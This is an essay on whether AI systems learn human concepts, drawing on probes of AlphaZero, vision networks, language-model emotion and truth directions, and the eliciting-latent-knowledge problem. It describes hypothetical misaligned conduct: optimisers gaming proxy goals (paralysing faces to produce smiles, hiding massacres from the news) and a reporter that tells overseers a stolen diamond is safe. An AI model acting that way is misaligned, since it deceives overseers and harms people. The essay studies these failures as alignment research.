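DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any concepts it shares with human players can't come from imitation, as they might in a network that learned about dogs from people's photographs and captions. AlphaZero's neural network estimates how likely each move is to be the best and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, and together they play at a superhuman level.

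McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in this network. They treated a concept as a function that gives a number for any chess position. "Has both bishops", for example, is 1 or 0. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose scoring rules people wrote by hand, and wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept they trained a probe on the activity of one layer:

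g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers that the layer produces, and w and b are what the probe learns. A penalty pushed most of the weights in w to zero, so that the probe couldn't do much computation of its own. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested it on 30,000 others and scored it by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept and c̄ is its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They repeated this for all 20 layers and at many points during a million steps of training.

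The board already contains everything needed to work out these concepts, so a layer can't add information about them but can make it easier to extract. A rising score therefore means that the network has partly computed the concept, which is close to what translation requires.

Most probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network. For many concepts, the probes' scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores usually rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. After 64,000 steps, the probe for Stockfish's overall score of a position reached an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that a second training run, from a different random start, developed the concepts in much the same way.

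McGrath and colleagues also tested how well human concepts could predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the best-fitting weights approached the values human players conventionally give the pieces. Material, meaning the number and value of the pieces, became important early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, noticed a similar order when he examined games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to a better understanding of material. He judged that the next version's main advantage was in king safety.

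This is better evidence for convergence than the similarity of two networks trained on the internet. It doesn't remove Harwood's objection, because AlphaZero and human players share a board, rules and an aim. Learners can also still differ where several choices work equally well. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and two other runs strongly favoured the other.

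### Where the human concepts faded

In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, the probes for Stockfish's measures of threats, material and *imbalance* (an adjustment for the combination of pieces each side has) did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers. The probe for threats improved and then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger, which is the pattern Olah's conjecture predicts.

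McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either discard this information after using it or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. They also consider that AlphaZero may assess threats differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's measure combines facts about which pieces are under attack with a judgement of how much each attack matters. Probes for specific facts did well, and the score for "the opponent could give checkmate next move" kept rising through the network.

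The results for material show a similar division. The simple difference in piece counts became easier to read from AlphaZero's later layers, while Stockfish's more elaborate measure, which adjusts the value of the pieces to the position, became harder to read. Much of what AlphaZero seems to have abandoned was therefore Stockfish's way of weighing the facts, which a human grandmaster might not accept either.

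In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors, its estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a capture in progress because the program's search will follow it to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take some account of what comes next. The two programs needed different concepts of a good position because their searches work differently.

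Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found an even sharper decline in another chess network, which has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed it for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (strong squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Probe accuracy was as high as 85 per cent in the early layers but typically only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 (guessing would give 50 per cent).

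Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes less human-like as the network becomes more capable. But they compared the layers of a single network, and its last layers are no more skilled at chess than its first. The last layers turn an assessment of the position into a move. A person who has noticed a strong knight and decided what to do about it may also have stopped thinking about the knight. A proper test of Olah's conjecture would have to compare weaker and stronger players, as McGrath and colleagues did by following AlphaZero through training.

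The same study has a more useful test of robustness, using Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order so that memorised openings don't help. When Lomasov and colleagues trained their most accurate kind of probe on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960, its accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For knight outposts it fell from 84 to 72 per cent. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, though the drop may be partly due to the probe, since it too had learned only from ordinary positions. Either way, a goal that relied on such a probe to find a concept would become less reliable after a fairly modest change to the game.

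### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they had already defined. When they broke the activity of AlphaZero's later layers into simpler parts without using human labels, most parts remained unexplained. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

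They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ is the activity along the worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they picked the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few of the network's numbers. Such a direction might correspond to something that AlphaZero's plan is trying to increase. For plans that seek to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

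To test whether each candidate was useful, Schut and colleagues chose an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. In the examples they report, it improved faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining direction was easier to rebuild from the activity produced by AlphaZero's games than from that produced by human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

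Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
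| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with that mix of gains and losses the error can't be below about 0.3, so the result is less certain than they suggest. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have just encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated solutions would have helped rule this out. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept.

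In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, where it attacked a knight and provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which allowed White to give up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them in this way. After studying the concept, the grandmaster improved from zero to two out of four.

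The results suggest that some concepts are alien only because nobody has come across them yet. In a related comment on Olah's conjecture, Hubinger said he thought the predicted fall in interpretability came from assuming that the human overseer has no help, and that an overseer with enough help might continue to understand more capable systems. AlphaZero's worked solutions gave people this kind of help.

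However, Schut and colleagues selected for concepts that were easy to teach. They considered only concepts that a single direction could represent, discarded nearly all of the candidates because an earlier AlphaZero couldn't usefully learn them, and recruited some of the best players in the world. We can't tell from this what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They also gave the grandmasters no name or definition for any concept. Finding a system's moves more often isn't enough for us to write a goal in its concepts or check that it has understood a goal in ours.

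### More accurate vision, less human features

Image recognition can test the prediction that a network's concepts of visible things will stay close to human ones. As in the studies of human brain scans, researchers fit a map from a network's activity to the responses of a monkey's neurons to the same pictures, focusing on neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. In the mid-2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict these neurons' responses better. Engineers who only wanted higher accuracy seemed to be arriving at the brain's solution.

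The trend didn't last. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) found in three experiments that networks became worse at predicting inferotemporal responses as their accuracy on ImageNet rose. The networks also relied on different visual features from those that drove the neurons. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reported that the match with primate vision was levelling off, and in some cases getting worse, as networks reached or passed human accuracy.

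Thomas Fel, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues had earlier found a similar trade-off with human perception. They compared 84 networks with records of which parts of a picture people find most useful for recognising what it shows. The more accurate networks tended to match people less well.

This rise and fall resembles Olah's curve, but his curve is about whether people can understand a network's concepts, and a feature unlike anything in a monkey's brain could still be easy to understand. The divergence may also have more to do with training than with skill, since the networks learn mostly from still photographs, while a monkey sees moving scenes and can act in them.

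The networks also kept using human categories. ImageNet's labels come from people, so a network that sorted the pictures by a better scheme of its own would score lower. Superhuman accuracy on such a test means agreeing with the labels more often than a typical person does, for instance about breeds of dog. But the networks used different evidence than people do to apply the labels. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the features people use may be the best guide to whether something is a dog. These results are evidence against that, at least for photographs.

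When an AI system's goal refers to a category, the features the system uses to recognise that category can matter as much as the category itself. A system that was meant to increase the number of dogs, but recognised them mainly by the texture of their fur, could raise its count by manufacturing furry cushions. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not reveal this problem.

Networks can match people more closely than this and still be accurate. Fel and colleagues achieved both with a training method, the *neural harmonizer*, that penalises a network for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. The 2023 study found that the method also improved the networks' predictions of inferotemporal responses. So several sets of features were compatible with the labels alone, and extra human data narrowed the range. This approach works for dogs because people can point to the parts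 of a picture that matter. It would be harder to use for a concept whose important features people can't identify.

### Kept, refined or dropped

A system that surpasses people might keep a human concept and add others, refine the concept, or replace it with a better one. A fall in a probe's score doesn't show which has happened. The network could still have the concept in a form the probe can't detect, or it could have replaced the concept with a more accurate version or dropped it entirely. The difference matters a great deal if the system's goal depends on the concept.

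AlphaZero appears to have kept the simple count of pieces. If a chess system had the goal of finishing every game with more pieces than its opponent, that goal would mean the same thing throughout training, however many new concepts the system learned. But the system could use those new concepts to achieve the goal in ways nobody intended. A strong enough system could decline to checkmate a helpless king and collect pawns instead. It would also turn down a winning queen sacrifice that left it behind in pieces at the end. Being ahead in pieces is only a proxy for winning, and keeping the concept intact would not change that.

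If the system refines a concept, the old and new versions agree in most cases. Where they disagree, which one the goal should follow depends on why people wanted the old one. For example, a system that tries to get the highest possible Stockfish score immediately after each of its moves, with no search, might capture a pawn with its queen even though the opponent could take the queen next move. This is because Stockfish relies on search, not the score, to account for such captures. Here the goal should follow a concept more like AlphaZero's, since the score was always meant to show who was winning. The answer was less obvious for diamond and the isotopes of carbon.

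Imbalance comes closest to being a concept that AlphaZero dropped. It had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning, and a linear probe couldn't detect it in the last of the 20 layers. If engineers had tied a goal to the network's representation of imbalance in that layer, in the way Wentworth proposed for retargeted search, the goal would no longer have referred to anything.

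In chess, a concept that the network dropped would be easy to recover. Stockfish's imbalance is a function of the pieces on the board, and AlphaZero always receives the whole board as input, so anyone can compute the concept again from that input. This works because the basic description of a chess position never changes. Most goals outside games have no such fixed description. If a system dropped the concept of a person, only the theorem about natural latents would guarantee that the system could still compute it, and only where the theorem's conditions held.

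*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers whether engineers could lock a system's concepts in place, but warns that a system unable to form new concepts may be limited in what it can learn. A system could avoid this limit by keeping the old concept alongside new ones, as AlphaZero did with the piece count. It might keep the old concept even if engineers didn't lock it. AlphaZero's training rewarded only winning, so it did nothing to preserve a concept that didn't help AlphaZero win. If a system's goal depends on a concept, further training on that goal should reinforce the concept, as Turner expected for diamond. But the training would preserve only as much of the concept as it tested, just as ImageNet preserved the label "dog" while the features behind it changed.

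## People and their wellbeing

Most goals that people would want a very capable system to pursue involve human beings and how well their lives go. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a difficulty with all such goals. Suppose a system tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world as highly as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves, they will probably come from news broadcasts, and the person will rank those worlds low. The system may then conclude that people want massacres to stay out of the news.

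The system has learned to improve the person's estimate of the world, but the person wants the world itself to be better, including parts they will never see. Someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they will never find out. In Wentworth's account, people's values are a function of latent variables in their world models, such as the missing friend's happiness. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's world model, correspond to those variables.

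Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person values. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, a system trying to help this person can adopt their world model and make worse predictions, or keep its own, which contains nothing for this value to apply to. The loss may be small, since someone who stops believing in ghosts usually still wants to protect their family. But better knowledge of the world doesn't determine what should replace the lost value. If a woman who leaves out food for her grandparents' spirits stops believing in spirits, she might tend their graves instead or give up the practice without replacing it.

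Wentworth contrasts ghosts with trees. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree gives it information about others, so it would have something for our word "tree" to refer to. So it matters whether the things people value are natural abstractions. Ghosts, curses and lucky numbers are not, because an accurate model needs them only to predict what believers say and do. Human beings are much stronger candidates. An alien would soon notice that the Earth has billions of creatures with nearly the same anatomy, and that some of them are in a better state than others, though it is less clear that its idea of a better state would match ours.

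### What the signs of wellbeing have in common

Wentworth and Lorell usually illustrate natural latents with gases, dogs and trees. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, objects that they very rarely discuss fuzzier concepts such as friendship or goodness, although much of the debate about alignment concerns such concepts. Its proposed test cases include monogamy and consciousness. Wellbeing isn't among them, but we can informally apply the two conditions for a natural latent to it.

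Suppose we observe a woman's face at lunch, a remark she makes that evening and the level of a stress hormone in her blood. All three tend to be better in a good week than in a bad one, so they probably have a common cause. For this cause to be a natural latent, each observation would have to reveal it almost completely. None does, because people smile out of politeness, complain out of habit and have high stress hormones after exercise. The cause would also have to account for everything the observations share. It probably doesn't, because a reserved person hides her feelings in both her face and her words, so her reserve also connects the two.

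Larger samples help with the first problem, as they did with rolls of a die. A month of observations gives a good idea of how the woman is doing, and so does the following month. But the two months most reliably share the things that change slowly, such as her health, income and temperament. If we compared observations from the same hour, we would find her mood instead. Physical locality helped us choose the variables for temperature, but it doesn't determine whether we should compare hours or months.

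Even good measures of wellbeing share little information with each other. If two measures are jointly normal with correlation ρ, they share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. A correlation of 0.9, which would be very high for two different measures of how someone feels, gives 1.2 bits, slightly more than the one bit needed to tell a good week from a bad one. By comparison, two chunks of air share about 30 bits about their temperature.

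The common cause might be the happiness that people report, the pleasantness of their experience, or how far they are getting what they want. A runner in the last mile of a marathon may be in pain while doing exactly what she wants, and may later call it one of the happiest days of her life. Countries also rank differently depending on which of these is measured. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Nordic countries usually come top, but when they ask about positive emotions, Latin American countries do.

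A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* pointed out that some concepts, such as flourishing, include a judgement about what is good. Two systems could therefore agree on every fact about the runner's body and mind and still disagree about how well she is doing. Isotopes caused the same kind of disagreement about diamond, but only in unusual cases, whereas disagreement about wellbeing arises in ordinary ones.

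### Choosing the best case and building a new one

It often doesn't matter which of these candidates a system uses, because they usually agree. The trouble starts when the system looks for extremes. Suppose it has to find the happiest person in a million using measure X, while we care about measure Y. Both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.9. If we count each in standard deviations above the average, then

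Y = 0.9 X + 0.44 Z

where Z is variation that has nothing to do with X, and 0.44 is √(1 − 0.9²). The highest X among a million people is about 4.9 on average, so the expected Y of the same person is 0.9 × 4.9, or 4.4. The highest Y in the group is also about 4.9, but it probably belongs to someone else. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on this effect, explains that many more people are slightly below the top on one factor than at the very top, so some of them are likely to be luckier in the other factors.

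The person chosen by the wrong measure therefore has a Y about half a standard deviation below the highest, but still above that of all but about six of the million. A system that only selects among existing lives can use a slightly wrong concept and do little harm.

The calculation assumes that the two measures have the same relationship at the extremes as elsewhere. Suppose X comes from a sensor, and a fault adds 60 standard deviations to ten of the million readings. The correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, which few researchers would notice. But the person with the highest reading will now be one of those ten, and their expected Y is only about 1.4.

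A strong optimiser can create cases in which its measure of wellbeing fails. It could paralyse people's faces if its goal is to produce smiles, or keep them on a drug that destroys their interest in everything else if its goal is pleasant experience. The correlation of 0.9 between X and Y describes lives that people have led so far, in which the same causes usually affect both, so we can't assume it holds in these new cases. Searching harder still raises Y, at nine-tenths of the rate at which it raises X, when the system only selects among existing kinds of case, but it can lower Y when the system creates new kinds.

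### Who counts as a human being

At present, "human being" is a very natural concept. A doctor who has studied a few bodies can treat millions of strangers, and almost any sample of human tissue contains enough DNA to show that it came from a human. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other creatures is clear. Some of the biggest fights are over embryos and fetuses, where the line isn't clear. He thinks human rights would be a more complicated idea if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived.

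New technology could produce many more unclear cases. An *upload*, for example, would be a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain, so it would have a human mind without a human body. Today, nearly everyone we call a human being has a human body, human parents, a human mind and a single continuous life. Each of these features picks out almost the same eight billion people, so a system can't learn from those people which feature matters.

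Suppose a system has the goal of keeping every human being alive, and it can scan a dying patient's brain only by destroying it. Whether the scan kills or saves the patient depends on whether a human being is a living body or a mind. If the goal is instead to have as many happy people as possible, the easiest method might be to run a billion copies of one contented upload. No measurement of the computers would settle whether that makes a billion happy people or one.

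Gradual changes to people offer no obvious place to draw a line. People might replace parts of their brains with electronics over several decades, or remove their capacity for boredom or grief. A system with the goal of satisfying people's preferences would have a reason to encourage changes that made people easier to satisfy.

The naturality of "human being" in today's world doesn't settle these cases. The translation theorem doesn't cover uploads, for the same reason it didn't cover carbon-14. Naturality also depends on what the world contains, so new concepts could become natural. If uploads became common, someone who had studied a few could predict a lot about the rest. A capable learner would then have one concept for biological people, another for uploads and a third for the kind of mind they share. All three would be natural, and the learner's predictions would be equally good whichever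 one its goal used.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down as the world model changes. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept into the new model. Sometimes there is only one reasonable way to do this, and he thinks that is mostly the case in physics. But the everyday idea of temperature can be extended in at least two ways, to the physicist's quantity or to the sensation of being hot or cold. These can differ, as when someone with a fever feels cold and shivers.

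Armstrong and his colleagues built a small test of this problem. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The system then sees pictures in which the word and the face don't match. Nothing in its training determines whether its goal was about faces or words, so to pass the test, the system has to come up with both possibilities.

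The new cases also help determine which possibilities are worth considering. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a simpler task, where a program learns to tell a picture of two zeros, one above the other, from a picture of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could use any small part of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If it then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can work out that the top and bottom digits are the features that vary separately.

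Natural abstractions could help with concept extrapolation in the same way. If uploaded minds existed, a system could learn from them that bodies and minds can be separated, and list both as possible meanings of "human being". It could leave out contrived meanings, such as one that covers people until 2040 and statues afterwards. Filan asked Armstrong about such sudden reversals, and Armstrong replied that a system should ignore them unless a person's behaviour or preferences hint at them. But even with a short list of natural meanings, someone would still have to choose between the body and the mind.

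Armstrong is more hopeful that a system could tell happy people from videos of them. A system that learned its goal from videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, since that interpretation fits its training perfectly. But a system with a good world model would also have a simple alternative, that the videos show real, happy people. Armstrong expects this to be the next best candidate once the first is ruled out. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it.

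If several candidates remain, he suggests combining them so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources, and each unit buys either two units of pleasure or one unit of satisfied preferences. If the system maximises the sum of the two, it spends everything on pleasure. If it maximises the sum of their logarithms, it spends 50 units on each. It never leaves either at zero, because the logarithm of a quantity falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero.

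Filan objected that no mixture works when two candidates rank the outcomes in opposite orders, and Armstrong agreed that such cases are hard. One example is scanning a dying patient's brain, which is a rescue on one view and a killing on the other. Armstrong also mentions that people could avoid some of these choices by not creating the cases that force them. He says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail.

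### Emotion inside language models

Language models already contain some of what a concept of wellbeing could be built from. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The directions differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this main dimension had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings of pleasantness.

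Much of this structure could come from vocabulary alone. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used *static word vectors*, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order. The stories never named the emotion, but the averages were enough to identify the right one out of 12 for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. Stories about grief, for example, share many words. So being able to read an emotion from a model's activity doesn't show that the model has a concept of it beyond these word associations.

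Barenholtz accepts that this method can't test two of the other findings. In the first, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking a painkiller, and varied only the dose. In the model's later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening dose, than at 1,000. In the second, they asked the model to choose between activities and added emotion directions to its internal activations while it read some of the options. They rated its preferences on the Elo scale used in chess. The average change in rating from adding "blissful" would raise the chance of choosing an activity from 50 to 77 per cent, and the average change from adding "hostile" would lower it from 50 to 15 per cent.

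Different models also share some of this structure. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how three models represent anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in stories and pictures. The median CKA between models was 0.99 when they used the same material, but with only six items CKA is high even by chance. A rough calculation with the formula from Shi and colleagues gives 0.6 to 0.9 for shuffled emotions.

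Xing and colleagues' better evidence comes from transferring emotion directions between models. They fitted a map from one model to another using general photographs without emotion labels. The mapped directions resembled the second model's own, and adding them to that model changed which emotions it detected in pictures. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also found consistent emotion directions across several languages.

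These results support convergence and translation for basic emotions, at least among models that learned from human text and pictures. But the concept of an emotion differs from the concept of how well someone's life is going. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current piece of text, whether the user, the assistant or a fictional character has it. They also trained a probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state. It did well on their test dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content. A system with the goal of increasing the activity of its "happy" direction could succeed by writing cheerful fiction.

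Pushing a model hard along a direction that represents an emotion may not produce more of that emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards joy gave fluent text, but steering it towards anger gave mostly garbled profanity.

AI systems may also be a new kind of case for the concept of wellbeing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on leading theories of wellbeing and of mental states, some language agents (language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan) may have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious. A system with the goal of promoting wellbeing might devote most of its effort to such agents if wellbeing means getting what one wants, because they are easy to copy. That effort might be wasted if wellbeing instead requires conscious pleasure, which the agents may lack.

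*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that language models already have states that affect their behaviour much as welfare would, whether or not they feel anything. One of its tests for attributing such a state is whether several measures agree, and so far they agree only partly. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found that models' stated preferences correlated with their choices in a virtual environment. However, small changes to the set-up altered the responses, and Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured welfare.

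In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) argues that three recent studies don't distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, judgements about how someone would feel, or role-play. In one of them, Ren and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations as if the models had taken part in them. They asked each model which of two conversations had made it happier, and separately asked it to rate each one from 1 to 7. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.47. By the same calculation as before, the best of a million conversations on one measure would be expected to score only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on the other, and about 11,000 of the million would score higher than that.

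## Honesty and acceptance of correction

People disagree about what makes a life go well, so developers might prefer to give a system a narrower goal, such as telling them the truth or letting them correct it. They could then use its help to settle harder questions and repair their own mistakes. Neither goal requires a theory of wellbeing, but both concern the system's relation to people, which makes them harder to define in terms of the outside world than a goal about diamonds.

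### What a system knows and what people would think

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to understand. Such a plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and its video would still look perfect.

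The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the reporter to answer truthfully in the other cases too.

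Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, a person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The translator finds the diamond's location and checks which description fits. A *human simulator* infers what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. The two agree in every case that people can label correctly. If a plan lets the diamond be stolen while the video still shows it in the vault, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

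If the diamond's location is a natural abstraction, the predictor probably has a variable for it, or variables from which a short calculation gives it. Training would then be more likely to produce the translator, because training tends to favour simple solutions and the simulator needs a model of how people interpret videos, including what they overlook. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible at first sight that translating is the most natural way to answer, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening. If the predictor's ontology were alien, the translation could be longer than the simulation, and training might produce the simulator instead.

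People's mistakes also favour the simulator, because it copies them and so fits the labels better. Suppose people mislabel 1 per cent of 10,000 answers and the simulator predicts every mistake. To fit the labels equally well, a learner using the translator would have to store a list of exceptions, which would take about 800 bits. A learner that selects the shortest complete description of the labels will therefore choose the translator only if it is at least about 800 bits shorter than the simulator. With a million labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 80,000 bits shorter. The advantage that a natural abstraction gives the translator doesn't grow with the number of labels, so enough flawed labels can outweigh it.

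A system that deals with people may also find "what a person would say" a natural concept. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, suggested that a system trying to get top marks in an exam might do better by predicting what the marker would accept than by thinking about what the question means. Natural abstractions can therefore make an honest reporter possible, but whether training produces one depends on which concept the system's goals attach to.

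Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they count a method as a failure if they can describe one plausible system for which it might produce the simulator. The natural abstraction hypothesis can't meet that standard, because it is a claim about what learners tend to do. But developers may have to accept a weaker standard, and researchers can test how easy it is to find truth in existing systems.

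### The search for a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, much of it written by people who are mistaken or lying. A model might predict such text better if it represented what is true separately from what the writer says. Early studies were encouraging. Without using labels, Burns and colleagues found a direction in a model's activity that gave consistent results when the same statement was called true and then false. Azaria and Mitchell found that probes trained on facts about several subjects also worked on another subject. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that true and false statements separate along a single direction, which carries over to new topics and sentence structures.

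*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked some of Marks and Tegmark's results against decoders given only the wording of each statement. One of their probes, trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, was right 97 per cent of the time when tested on translations from Spanish, in models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable values). The decoder given only the wording was right 49 per cent of the time. The vocabulary of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish, so this is good evidence that the models represent the truth of simple statements in a way that is shared across topics.

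The same probes did much worse when they were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. The wording decoder got every statement wrong, presumably because it had learned to label any statement with the bigger number first as true. The probe in the smaller model scored 7 per cent, so it seems to have learned much the same rule. The probe in the larger model scored 55 per cent, which is close to guessing.

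Most later studies use a measure called AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gives 0.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that results depend on which layer is probed. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" in a model with 32 layers. The probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4, but until about layer 10 they classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards, as if they detected only whether a city and a country go together. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence. An early study that probed the wrong layer could have concluded that the model had no general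 concept of truth.

A probe trained on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. This rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to assess the statement. But a probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. In some of these cases the model may not have worked out the answer, which would leave little for the probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

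### Whether a model's own answers share one direction

The truth of a statement about Paris is a fact about the world, but whether a model has just answered a question correctly depends partly on the model, and results from probing for this are less consistent. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise a model's correct answers on seven sets of questions. Probes trained on general knowledge worked on other general knowledge questions, but those trained on biology or mathematics mostly did not work on other sets. A probe trained on six of the sets still did badly on the seventh.

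Azizian and colleagues attribute this to the probes' directions being nearly at right angles, since most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. "Nearly orthogonal" is too strong a description, because two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are only 60 degrees apart, while random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, like theirs, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The probes could therefore share a good deal of structure and still count as orthogonal by this definition.

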